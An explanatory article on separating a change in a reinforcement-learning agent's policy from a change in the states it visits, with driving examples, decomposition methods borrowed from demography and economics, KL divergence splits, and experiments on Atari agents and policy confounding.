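# Telling a change in an agent's policy from a change in the states it visits

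## Why a fixed policy can look different

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that act repeatedly and learn from rewards. It describes behaviour as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a game-playing program, a robot's controller or a language model, and the environment is everything that responds to them. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in every state. The environment's initial-state distribution gives the probability that a run starts in each state, and its transition dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

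An observer can rarely inspect the policy π directly. Logs contain actions, whole runs (trajectories), or statistics computed from them, such as a crash rate or an average score. When one of these statistics changes, the agent may be acting differently in situations it had already met, or it may be meeting different situations and responding to each as it would have before. An engineer who confuses the two may retrain a sound policy or leave a faulty one running.

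### Visitation and occupancy

The visitation distribution d(s) records how often each state comes up when a given policy runs in a given environment. Touati, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization*, use the standard discounted definition:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

Here Pr(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s after t steps. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the whole add up to 1. Multiplying by the policy gives the occupancy measure,

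ρ(s,a) = d(s) π(a|s),

which is the (discounted) share of steps in which the agent is in s and does a. Adding ρ up over the actions gives back the visitation distribution, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, explains, and adding it up over the states gives the overall frequency of an action. The review also describes an unnormalised version, which simply counts visits over a finite trip, and warns that a count of decisions measures time only after weighting by how long each episode lasts. For a car, the share of decisions taken in front of an obstacle and the share of minutes spent there can be quite different numbers.

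Suppose a driving agent distinguishes only two states, clear road and obstacle ahead. It brakes with probability 0.1 on clear road and 0.8 before an obstacle. If obstacles make up 10% of the states it visits, it brakes 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 17% of the time. In a district where they make up 40%, it brakes 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 38% of the time. The braking rate more than doubles even though the policy is the same.

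The same reasoning applies beyond braking, because the average over steps of any quantity f(s,a) equals Σ d(s) π(a|s) f(s,a), which depends on both the state distribution d and the policy π. That formula doesn't cover statistics that depend on the order of steps, such as the longest run of braking. But they too depend on both the policy and the environment, because the probability of a trajectory is the product of the initial-state probability, the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities.

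Statistics about human drivers have the same problem. Waymo (2026) compared the 50 most populous urban areas of the United States and found that the rate at which people are involved in fatal crashes varies greatly among them. Roads and traffic differ between regions, and driving habits presumably do too, so we can't tell from the crash rates alone how much of the variation comes from each.

### Four cases

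An agent's policy and the states it visits can each change or stay the same. The driving agent, which starts with a braking rate of 17%, gives an example of each combination.

| Policy | States | Obstacles | Braking probability, clear road / obstacle | Overall braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 10% | 0.1 / 0.8 | 17% |
| Same | Changed | 40% | 0.1 / 0.8 | 38% |
| Changed | Same | 10% | 0.33 / 0.8 | 38% |
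| Changed | Changed | 40% | 0.1 / 0.275 | 17% |

A rate of 38% can thus come from the original driver in heavy traffic, or from a driver on the original roads that brakes in a third of the states without an obstacle. It is worse when the policy and the states it visits both change but the rate stays at 17%. The car now fails to brake in nearly three out of four obstacle states, yet a monitor that tracks overall braking shows no change. The rate can even stay at 17% when only the policy changes, for example to one that ignores obstacles and brakes with probability 0.17 in every state.

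The overall rate of each action hides these changes because it sums ρ(s,a) over the states. Counting each state-action pair separately would reveal them. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that, in a single environment, two policies with the same occupancy measure visit the same states and choose actions with the same probabilities in each state they visit. The policies can differ by any amount in states that neither visits, since π(a|s) = ρ(s,a)/d(s) is undefined where d(s) is zero.

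An agent can visit states in the same proportions even after its policy changes. Bergerault and colleagues construct a two-player, three-state game in which two joint policies each spend a third of the time in every state, yet one earns an average reward of 2/3 per step and the other −1. A changed occupancy measure also doesn't prove that the policy changed, because occupancy depends on the initial-state distribution and the transitions as well. *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that policy and occupancy correspond one to one only while the initial-state distribution and transitions stay fixed.

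### The feedback loop

The agent's actions help determine which state comes next, so d(s) depends partly on the policy. So far we have ignored this and treated the share of obstacles as if it depended only on the district.

Suppose a car on clear road meets an obstacle at the next step with probability 0.02. Once it faces an obstacle, it gets clear at the next step with probability 0.1 if it brakes and 0.5 if it steers around without braking. The original policy brakes with probability 0.8 and steers with probability 0.2, so it leaves the obstacle state with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. In the long run, obstacles make up 0.02/(0.02 + 0.18) = 10% of the states it visits. If the probability of meeting an obstacle rises to 0.12, as it might in a busier district, the same policy faces obstacles in 40% of states.

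If the road stays the same but the policy changes so that the car always brakes before an obstacle, the car gets clear with probability 0.1. It therefore waits longer behind each obstacle and finds one ahead in 0.02/0.12, or about 17%, of its states. Its overall braking rate rises to 25%. An analyst who noticed only that obstacles had become more common might well blame the traffic, even though the change in policy produced the extra obstacle states. A shift in visitation alone is therefore no evidence for or against a change of policy.

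Feedback can also make a fixed policy look good in testing and bad on the road. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car trained to copy human drivers at a yellow light. In the training data, the previous action predicts the current one almost all the time, so the car learns to repeat its last action. This works on held-out human data, but on the road, one mistaken press of the brake becomes part of the car's next input, and the car keeps braking. The past action can affect that input indirectly, by changing where the car is, or directly, if the policy takes its own last action as an input.

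The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how small errors carry the learner into states that the expert rarely or never visited, where the errors accumulate. In the worst case, an error rate of ε per step leads to a total error on the order of T²ε over T steps, compared with Tε if errors did not compound. Results in practice are often better than this bound. Spencer and colleagues found that simply copying the expert did very well on the standard benchmarks, which they took as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy.

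Touati and colleagues restate an inequality that limits how much a change in policy can alter the states an agent visits. The distance between two policies' visitation distributions is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average distance between their action probabilities. With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 198, so the bound allows a policy difference that is barely measurable in any one state to produce a very large difference in where the agent goes, though it doesn't imply that this will happen.

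*General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) compares policies in toy environments. In one, getting through a doorway depends on a single action, so two policies that choose nearly the same actions visit different parts of the environment. In another, two policies differ widely, but only in states that neither can reach, so they behave identically.

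### What counts as the state

All of this assumes that the state s includes everything the policy's choice depends on, including memory. Suppose the driving agent brakes more readily for a minute after a near miss. An analyst who logs only the camera image will find the same image followed by different actions on different days, and will wrongly report a policy change.

In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) show that simulated robot policies with frozen weights can act differently on the same current input. The robot has to put a block back on the tray it came from. Two different histories lead to the same image, joint positions and instruction, with both trays empty, so only the stored history differs. Under shared random seeds, the action differed in all 64 pairs they audited. They also replaced the stored history mid-run with one from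 an episode that had the opposite target, and all 48 continuations for each of two policies went to the replacement history's target.

The robots did not use their memory well. Both histories led to the right tray under every seed in only 20 of the 64 pairs. But anyone who treated the current input as the whole state would have counted 64 policy changes when there were none.

For a language model, the state is the text so far. *Hista and Numca* (2026) defines it as the system prompt, the user's prompt and every token (word or word fragment) generated up to that point. The action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the same set-up and takes the distribution of prompts as the initial-state distribution. Within a single reply, the environment supplies only the prompt, and the model generates everything that follows.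 Because the text only grows, a reply passes through any given prefix at most once, so the unnormalised d(s) is the probability that the model reaches that prefix. Over a longer exchange, the text also includes users' messages and the output of tools, so the same question asked at the end of two different conversations gives two different states.

For example, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for about six weeks in 2026 that its quality had dropped. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026), the company traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model, none of which altered the model's weights. One change was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. According to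 a passage of the company's report quoted by Willison (2026), this made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive". The bug changed the model's state, because the same weights were now continuing conversations with the earlier reasoning removed.

Another of the changes, a lower default for reasoning effort, is harder to classify. Anthropic reversed it on April 7 after users reported that the tool felt less intelligent. The lower setting is a change in state if the policy is defined as the weights, which Anthropic says stayed the same, but a change in policy if the policy is defined as the product customers receive. Either definition works, provided the analyst chooses it before making the comparison.

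*MMLA* (2026), a proposal for agents that keep learning while they work, describes a test for telling a change in the agent's policy from a change in the states it visits. The test holds the context, memory, workspace and randomness fixed and checks whether the distribution of the agent's proposals still changes. Swapping the memory then measures its effect separately. If something can't be held fixed, the comparison measures several effects together. The paper illustrates the test with a worked example but reports no measurements.

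### Where the environment can change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, name five places where a shift can start:

- the initial-state distribution: trips begin in the city centre instead of at a suburban depot;
- the observation mechanism: dirt on the lens alters the picture of an unchanged street;
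- the transition dynamics: on ice, the same pressure on the brake leaves the car somewhere else;
- the reward mechanism: the operator starts to score punctuality more highly;
- the policy implementation: engineers compress the same parameters to run on a cheaper chip, and the action probabilities move.

They treat a change in the states visited after the start as an effect of one of these or of learning, never as a source, and they do not count learning updates as shifts. Their list is not divided into changes in the policy and changes in the states. A compressed policy with different action probabilities is a changed policy, and so is one that has learned. Dirt on the lens changes the states, because the policy acts on the camera image. A new reward rule affects a fixed policy's behavior only if the agent receives the reward as an input. Otherwise, it affects behavior only through later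 training.

The scenes an agent sees can also vary without any shift in the environment. If obstacles move one cell at every step under a fixed rule, the agent sees a different scene each time, and two short stretches of its log can differ for that reason alone.

Wibowo and colleagues also argue that changes in several of these mechanisms cannot cancel out in the full joint record of states, observations, actions and rewards, because each mechanism generates a different part of it. The changes can appear to cancel when part of the record is hidden. In their example, an agent at first begins 70% of its runs on the left, and its camera works properly. After the change, it begins only 30% of its runs there, but the camera now swaps left and right. The agent observes "left" at the start of 70% of its runs in both periods, but in those runs it is on the left in the first period and on the right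 in the second. The fault can become detectable only once the agent moves and the picture moves the wrong way. They leave open the problem of how to infer from observed data which mechanism changed.

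## Splitting a behaviour change into two parts

Suppose an analyst knows the visitation distribution and the policy in two periods: d₁ and π₁ in the old period, d₂ and π₂ in the new one. Summed over the states, the change in the frequency of an action a is

Δ = Σ d₂(s)π₂(a|s) − Σ d₁(s)π₁(a|s)

To divide this change, the analyst needs a quantity that neither period supplies: how often the old policy would take the action if it met the new states in their new proportions, Σ d₂(s)π₁(a|s). Adding and subtracting it gives

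Δ = Σ [d₂(s) − d₁(s)] π₁(a|s) + Σ d₂(s) [π₂(a|s) − π₁(a|s)]

The left-hand sum is the visitation effect, where the states change but the policy stays fixed, and the right-hand sum is the fixed-state policy effect, where only the action probabilities change.

In the driving example, obstacles rise from 10% to 40% of the states the agent visits, and its probability of braking before an obstacle falls from 0.8 to 0.6. On clear road it still brakes with probability 0.1. Its overall braking rate rises from 0.17 to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30. The old policy on the new states would have braked at a rate of 0.38, so the visitation effect is +0.21 and the fixed-state policy effect is −0.08. The car now brakes less often before an obstacle, but anyone who saw only the overall rate would think it had become more cautious.

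### Why the order matters

The analyst could just as well have changed the policy first. The new policy on the old states would brake at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15. The policy effect is then −0.02, and the visitation effect, from 0.15 to 0.30, is +0.15.

| Method | Visitation effect | Fixed-state policy effect | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the states first | +0.21 | −0.08 | | +0.13 |
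| Change the policy first | +0.15 | −0.02 | | +0.13 |
| Measure both from the old period | +0.21 | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.13 |
| Average the two orders | +0.18 | −0.05 | | +0.13 |

The two orders give different results because the same drop of 0.2 in braking probability applies to 10% of visits in one calculation and 40% in the other. Measuring both effects from the old period leaves a remainder, the interaction term Σ (d₂ − d₁)(π₂ − π₁), which here is 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.06. This term is zero whenever only the policy or only the visitation has changed, so the order makes no difference in those cases.

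Both orders are correct, but they measure the effect of the new software over different mixes of states. The −0.02 is its effect over the old mix, which is all an engineer could have calculated before the traffic changed. The −0.08 is its effect over the mix the car encounters now.

The two orders can even give policy effects with opposite signs. Suppose the new policy also brakes a little more on clear road, with probability 0.15. On the old mix of states, it would raise the braking rate by 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.025, and on the new mix it would lower the rate by 0.05. Averaging the two effects gives −0.0125, which makes the policy look almost unchanged. When the interaction is large, it is safer to report both orders or the change in each state.

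### Kitagawa, Oaxaca and Blinder

Demographers faced the same problem when they compared death rates, because a population can have a higher death rate simply by being older. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a solution in 1955. As Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, explain, she split the difference between two populations' rates into a part due to their composition and a part due to the rates within each group. Her two-part formula weights each difference by the average of the two populations. In the notation for agents it reads

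visitation effect = Σ ½[π₁(a|s) + π₂(a|s)] [d₂(s) − d₁(s)]

policy effect = Σ ½[d₁(s) + d₂(s)] [π₂(a|s) − π₁(a|s)]

For the driving agent, this gives 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.3 = +0.18 and 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.05. Each is the average of the values from the two orders. Kitagawa also gave a three-part version, with the interaction as a separate part.

In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published regression versions of this split and applied them to wage gaps. They separated the part of a gap that comes from differences in workers' characteristics from the part that comes from differences in how much each characteristic pays. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is the special case in which the outcome is yes or no, the characteristics are categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. The braking example fits this case because the agent either brakes or doesn't,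 and the road is either clear or has an obstacle ahead. The regression version suits an agent whose state consists of continuous quantities such as speed and distance, so that hardly any state occurs twice.

Economists call the part attributed to different coefficients "unexplained". *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender disparities in the United Kingdom, notes that this part also contains the effect of unobserved factors. For an agent, those factors include any part of the state that the analyst left out.

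Suppose there are two kinds of obstacle, and the car has always braked for pedestrians with probability 0.9 and for parked cars with probability 0.4. In the old period 80% of its obstacles were pedestrians, so it braked before 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of obstacles. In the new period only 40% are pedestrians, so it brakes before 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 60%. These figures match the original example, but the policy has not changed. When the states are divided into three kinds instead of two, the whole +0.13 is a visitation effect.

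An analyst who wants to know which states produced the visitation effect must also choose what constant, if any, to subtract from the braking probabilities. With nothing subtracted, in the states-first order, obstacles contribute 0.3 × 0.8 = +0.24 and clear road contributes −0.3 × 0.1 = −0.03. Because the shares always add up to 1, subtracting the same constant from every braking probability changes the separate contributions but not their total. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) subtract the old overall rate in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, which deals with sales figures for online marketplaces. Here that rate is 0.17, and subtracting it gives contributions of +0.189 from obstacles and +0.021 from clear road. Clear road's contribution is now positive because the car brakes less than average there, so a smaller share of clear road raises the overall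 rate.

### Attributing the change to causes

The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of candidate causes. A new district, a dirty lens and a software update can be introduced in six orders, while ten changes can be introduced in more than three million. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) deal with this by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Each player's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join. The shares add up to the total payoff, and a player that never changes the payoff gets zero.

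The players in their method are causal mechanisms. The analyst draws an acyclic graph of which variables directly affect which others, and the mechanism of a variable is its probability distribution given its direct causes. They tried the method on United States census data from 1994, to explain why a larger share of men than of women earned over $50,000. Their graph had education affecting occupation and both affecting income. Almost the whole gap came from the mechanism for occupation, meaning that men and women with the same education held different jobs. The mechanisms for education and income each contributed close to zero.

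In the simplest graph for an agent, the state affects the action, so the mechanisms are the state distribution d(s) and the policy π(a|s). Each mechanism's Shapley value is its contribution averaged over the two orders in which the mechanisms can be changed, as in Kitagawa's formula. In *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022) derive the same two-cause average for a single case, such as one person's credit score after both the person's finances and the scoring model have changed. They point out that this average depends on two counterfactuals: the new model on the old inputs and the old model on the new inputs.

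The causal graph has to come from outside the data. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses Shapley values to explain why a fixed prediction model performs worse in a new setting. The paper constructs two cases with the same performance loss. In one, the model's input causes the outcome and the input has shifted; in the other, the outcome causes the input and the outcome has shifted. The right attribution differs between the cases, but an analyst generally cannot tell from observational data which case holds. The method therefore assumes that the graph is known and that the analyst observes every variable in it.

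Averaging over orders also has critics. Zhou and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2021 paper that advocated it, argue that if the causes have a unique causal order, the Shapley value averages over orders that could never occur. They prefer to change each variable's causes before changing its own mechanism. In their simulations, where price affects the number of units sold, both methods found the right answer when only the price changed, and theirs came closer when both mechanisms changed. This is limited evidence for their method, because they define the true contribution by the causal order, which is the quantity their method estimates.

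For an agent, their rule would change the states first and assign −0.08 to the policy. But the objection to changing the policy first is weak here, because an engineer can test a new policy on old states by feeding old camera images to the new software. Over a whole run, causation also goes both ways, since each action helps determine the next state.

### Splitting a divergence instead of a rate

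The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is one of several measures of how far apart two distributions are. It detects changes that cancel out in an overall action frequency. KL(P₂‖P₁) is the average of log(P₂/P₁) over outcomes drawn from P₂. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

Applied to the occupancy measure ρ(s,a) = d(s)π(a|s), it separates neatly. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

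log(ρ₂/ρ₁) = log(d₂/d₁) + log(π₂/π₁)

Averaging both sides over ρ₂ gives the chain rule, which *Dual-Force* (2025), a paper on learning varied behaviours from recorded data, proves in the same way:

KL(ρ₂‖ρ₁) = KL(d₂‖d₁) + Σ d₂(s) KL(π₂(·|s)‖π₁(·|s))

For the driving agent, with natural logarithms, the state term is 0.311. The policies differ by 0.105 before an obstacle and are identical on clear road, so the policy term is 0.4 × 0.105 = 0.042, or 12% of the total. There is no interaction term, and neither part can be negative. In the earlier case, where the rate stayed at 17% because braking before obstacles had fallen to 0.275, the state term is again 0.311 and the policy term is 0.256, so a monitor that tracked these terms would have raised an alarm.

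However, the dependence on order remains as a dependence on the direction of the KL divergence. KL(ρ₁‖ρ₂) weights the policy difference by the old states, and the policy's part falls to 0.009 out of 0.235, or 4%. Budhathoki and colleagues concede that the need for a reference distribution spoils the additivity a little, and think the problem "hard if not impossible to avoid". When the change happens over time, they favour measuring how surprising the new data are under the old model, which is the direction used in the chain rule above. The KL divergence also loses the sign of the change, so it doesn't show whether the car brakes more or less.

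### Whole trajectories

The same divergence gives a different account when it compares whole runs. If both policies run in the same environment, the initial-state and transition probabilities in a trajectory's probability are identical for both and cancel in the ratio. Only the action probabilities remain. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, prove the resulting formula for conversations with a language model:

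KL(trajectories₂‖trajectories₁) = E₂[ Σₜ KL(π₂(·|sₜ)‖π₁(·|sₜ)) ]

Here E₂ is the average over runs of the new policy. The formula also holds token by token within one reply.

Unlike the chain rule for occupancy measures, this formula has no state term. Both are correct, as a small example shows. A trip begins at a fork, where the old policy turns left with probability 0.8 and the new one with probability 0.6. Each road then takes one more step, with only one action available. The trajectory divergence is 0.105, all from the choice at the fork. The occupancy divergence is also 0.105, but half of it is a state term, because half of all steps take place on the two roads and the new policy visits those roads in different proportions. If each road took nine steps, the state term would be 90% of the total, even though the policies would still differ only at the fork.

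An observer who watches a whole run sees the car turn, so they learn nothing more about the policy from finding it on the left road afterwards. If they instead see only a single step, drawn at random from the run, they have no record of the turn, and the car's position is evidence about it. The occupancy measure describes these single steps, so it can include under "states" a difference that the policy produced earlier. In a finite run with all steps weighted equally, the occupancy measure never exceeds the trajectory divergence, because picking one step only discards information.

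When two policies act in the same environment, recording the next state as well as the state and action doesn't help to tell them apart. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022) proves that the divergence between the two policies' distributions over triples of state, action and next state equals the divergence between their distributions over pairs of state and action.

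If the environments differ, their probabilities no longer cancel, so the trajectory divergence gains a term comparing the initial-state distributions and, at every step, a term comparing the distributions of the next state given the current state and action. Gagliardi and Russo (2020), in *On a probabilistic approach to synthesize control policies from example datasets*, use this form of the divergence to design a controller for a car merging onto a highway, starting from recorded test drives. The recordings may come from a different car. Gagliardi and Russo note that the demonstrator's policy is then generally not the best way to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour.

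The two feedback examples from the first section show how the trajectory and occupancy divergences differ. When the chance of meeting an obstacle rose from 0.02 to 0.12 and the policy stayed the same, the long-run trajectory divergence is about 0.072 per step, all from transitions. The occupancy divergence is 0.311, all from states. When only the policy changed, so that the car began to brake before every obstacle, the trajectory divergence is 0.037 per step, all from actions. The occupancy divergence is 0.058, of which 0.021 is a state term even though the environment did not change.

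### The counterpart for returns

Engineers often care less about how frequently an agent brakes than about its return, the discounted sum of its rewards. The performance difference lemma, usually credited to Kakade and Langford (2002), expresses the difference in expected return J between two policies in one environment. In the form given by Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, it is equivalent to

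J(π₂) − J(π₁) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d₂(s) Σ π₂(a|s) A₁(s,a)

The advantage A₁(s,a) is the gain from taking action a once in state s and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy from the start. The weights d₂ are the new policy's visitation distribution.

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof that the difference between the two policies' expected returns equals the expected discounted sum of the old policy's advantages at the steps taken by the new policy. At each step, the advantage has the same expected value as rₜ + γV₁(sₜ₊₁) − V₁(sₜ), where rₜ is the reward and V₁(s) is the old policy's expected return from s. When these terms are multiplied by γᵗ and summed, every V₁ term cancels except the first, which leaves the new policy's return minus the old policy's expected return from the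 starting state.

A trip with two decisions and no discounting shows why the choice of visitation distribution matters. At a fork, the car can take the main road, which earns a reward of 5, or a shortcut with an obstacle on it. At the obstacle, braking earns 8 and not braking earns 0. The old policy always takes the main road, but would brake half the time if it reached the obstacle. The new policy always takes the shortcut and always brakes, so it earns 8 instead of 5.

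Under the old policy, the short cut is worth 4, so choosing it has an advantage of −1. Braking at the obstacle has an advantage of 8 − 4 = +4. The new policy visits both states, so the correct gain is −1 + 4 = +3. The old policy never visits the obstacle, so weighting the same advantages by the old policy's visits gives −1, and an engineer who relied on the old data would reject an improvement.

*Muesli* (2021), a paper on training algorithms, writes the gain as the sum of these two pieces, the advantage under the old visitation (here −1) and a correction for the change in visitation (here +4). The old visitation gives the exact gain only when combined with the new policy's values. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) uses this mirror form. At the fork, the new policy's value is 8 on the short cut and 5 on the main road, so the difference is again +3. Calculating returns therefore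 involves the same choice of order as calculating action frequencies, and the result is exact only if the states come from one policy and the values from the other.

Sandhu and Parr note that the correction vanishes for an infinitesimal policy change, so the current state visitation is enough. For real updates, they calculate that with γ = 0.99, improvement is guaranteed only if no state's action probabilities change by more than about a quarter of one percent. Two widely used training algorithms, TRPO and PPO, make updates at least 20 times too large for this guarantee, but people still use them successfully.

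The lemma also applies to action frequencies. If the car earns a reward of 1 each time it brakes, then (1 − γ)J is its discounted braking rate. Like the trajectory divergence, the lemma has no separate term for states, because each advantage already accounts for the later states the action leads to.

### Two policies in two environments

The split into d and π treats them as separate mechanisms, each of which could change while the other stayed the same. For an acting agent that is not true of d. *Live in the Moment* (2022), a paper on learned models of environments, gives the equation that any visitation distribution satisfies:

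d(s′) = (1 − γ) Pr(s₀ = s′) + γ Σ d(s)π(a|s) Pr(s′|s,a)

The states an agent visits depend on its policy π, so only the policy and the environment can change independently. To separate their effects, an analyst must run each policy in each environment.

Suppose a car that steers past obstacles without braking tends to move into denser traffic, while one that brakes drops back into lighter traffic. (In the first section's feedback example, braking had the opposite effect because it kept the car waiting behind the obstacle.) The policy depends only on whether there is an obstacle ahead. The following rates are illustrative, with the share of obstacle states in brackets.

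| | Old environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.17 (10%) | 0.345 (35%) |
| New policy | 0.20 (20%) | 0.30 (40%) |

The observed change is still from 0.17 to 0.30. In the old environment, the new policy would brake at a rate of 0.15 in the states the old policy visits, so its fixed-state policy effect is −0.02. But when the new policy drives there itself, it meets twice as many obstacles and brakes at a rate of 0.20, so the closed-loop policy effect is +0.03. The new policy brakes less in every obstacle state, but it brakes more often overall because it encounters more obstacles.

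In the new environment, the closed-loop effect has the opposite sign (0.30 − 0.345 = −0.045). Traffic there is dense whatever the car does, and the new policy makes obstacles only five percentage points more frequent.

The crossing also splits the visitation effect of +0.15, measured in the policy-first order, into two parts. The extra obstacles that the agent meets under the new policy in the old environment account for +0.05, and the move to the new environment accounts for +0.10. An analyst who attributed the whole +0.15 to traffic would overstate its contribution by 50%.

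The environment effect still depends on the order of the changes, since it is +0.175 under the old policy and +0.10 under the new one. The Shapley averages are +0.1375 for the environment and −0.0075 for the policy, compared with +0.18 for states and −0.05 for actions in the original split. Both pairs add up to +0.13. They differ because extra obstacles caused by the new policy count as a policy effect in the crossing and as a visitation effect in the original split.

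### Matching the quantity to the question

The fixed-state comparison is the right one for testing whether the software now acts differently in the same situation. It works best state by state, because increases in some states can offset decreases in others and make the average zero.

The closed-loop effect in the environment concerned is the right measure for predicting what will happen after a release or a rollback. If the operator in the new district were considering a return to the old software, applying the old policy to the states in the current logs would predict a braking rate of 0.38. The actual rate would be 0.345, because the old policy's steering would lead it to encounter fewer obstacles. The log-based estimate would therefore overstate the increase as 0.08 instead of 0.045.

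When the interaction is large, there is no single answer to how much of the past rise was due to the software. If the district changed in March and the software in April, the operator can follow that order and attribute an increase of 0.175 to the change of district and a decrease of 0.045 to the software update. If both changed on the same day, the operator has to choose an order or an average, and should say which.

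A full crossing requires a copy of the old policy and access to both environments. The old environment is often harder to recover than the old policy, since last year's traffic, for example, can't be brought back. A simulator can stand in for it. An analyst who has only records from the two periods has to estimate the missing combinations from those records.

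## Experiments that freeze the policy and change the states

If an experimenter stops training and changes only the states an agent visits, the fixed-state policy effect is zero by construction, so any change in the agent's behaviour must come from the states. Researchers have run such experiments on game-playing agents and, more recently, on language models.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

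In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied agents that play Amidar, an Atari game that resembles Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of line segments, scores by crossing a segment for the first time, and loses by touching any of five enemies. The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate the return of each action and take the action with the highest estimate. Their input was the last four frames of the screen.

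They sorted the game's states by how a trained agent could come to meet them:

- On-policy states are those the agent reaches, with more than negligible probability, when it follows its own policy from the normal start.
- Off-policy states are those that some other policy would reach from the same start, but this agent's policy doesn't.
- Unreachable states are valid positions in the game that no policy can reach from the normal start.

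An agent may score well in off-policy states because it remembers visiting them early in training, while it was still exploring. A good score in unreachable states can't come from remembering them, because the agent can't have visited them.

The researchers produced off-policy states by letting something other than the agent's policy choose the moves for part of the game. Four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over partway through a sample of the longer games. In other runs it took over from a different trained agent, or played by itself until the researchers forced it to make 10 or 20 random moves. The switch came after 100 to 900 steps. The researchers produced unreachable states by writing their own version of the game, which let them edit the board before play began. As a control, they trained a separate agent on each edited game to find out how well a DQN could play it.

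| Edit to the game | Score of an agent trained on the edited game, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Add one line segment | 94% |
| Start the player somewhere else | 90% |
| Fill in one to four segments | 77% |
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

The ordinary agents did worst when the player started elsewhere or some segments were already filled in. In both conditions they mostly stood still and often lost without crossing any segments. In one example, filling in a single segment cut the reward by a factor of about ten, although it left the agent with less to do. The control rules out that these edited games were simply too hard, since agents trained on them reached 90% and 77% of the baseline. It does not rule this out for the games with fewer enemies, where even the specially trained agent reached only 14%.

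The networks also overestimated their future reward in off-policy and unreachable states, whereas their errors in the normal game were small and centred on zero. An agent that saw more varied states in training, because it began every game with 50 random moves, earned nearly twice the reward in the edited games and after human openings.

The network had assigned "stand still" to those screens all along, and nothing in normal play had revealed it.

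### Policy confounding

Training can produce this kind of hidden weakness because the agent's policy determines which states it learns from. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes one way this happens, called policy confounding, in which the policy creates a correlation between two parts of the state and the agent learns to rely on it. The paper's main example is the Frozen T-Maze.

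1. In the starting cell the agent sees a green or a purple signal. It must travel to the far end of the maze and enter the goal of the same colour, which earns +1. The other goal costs 1, and every step costs 0.1. The agent sees its location throughout but the signal only at the start, so it has to remember the colour.
2. Early in training it wanders, and it may be anywhere in the maze after either signal. To choose the right goal it needs both its location and the remembered colour.
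3. It then settles on two routes that don't overlap, moving up after green and down after purple. On the upper route the signal is now always green.
4. Location alone therefore predicts the reward, and the network gradually stops using the remembered colour. This costs it nothing while it keeps to its two routes.
5. For the test, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slide from one route to the other. An agent that saw green now finds itself on the purple route. Its policy responds only to location, so it continues to the purple goal.

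The researchers evaluated the same policy in both mazes, so the drop in return on the ice comes from the states. These are off-policy states as Witty and colleagues define them, because an agent in the original maze could have crossed between the routes by choice.

Under the formal definition, a representation is confounded if observing a situation and creating it by intervention lead to different predictions. Under the trained policy, an agent that arrives at the green goal always earns +1, because it goes there only after a green signal. If an experimenter places the agent at the green goal, the signal may have been either colour, so the reward may be +1 or −1. The two predictions differ, so a representation that keeps only the location is confounded.

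Poor scores on the ice could have had another cause, so Suau and colleagues checked directly whether the network used the signal. They gave it the same ten past observations twice, changing only the colour, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting action probabilities. Before training, the colour made almost no difference anywhere. After 10,000 steps it made a large difference in the top right cell. By 100,000 steps that difference had disappeared, and the colour mattered only at the start.

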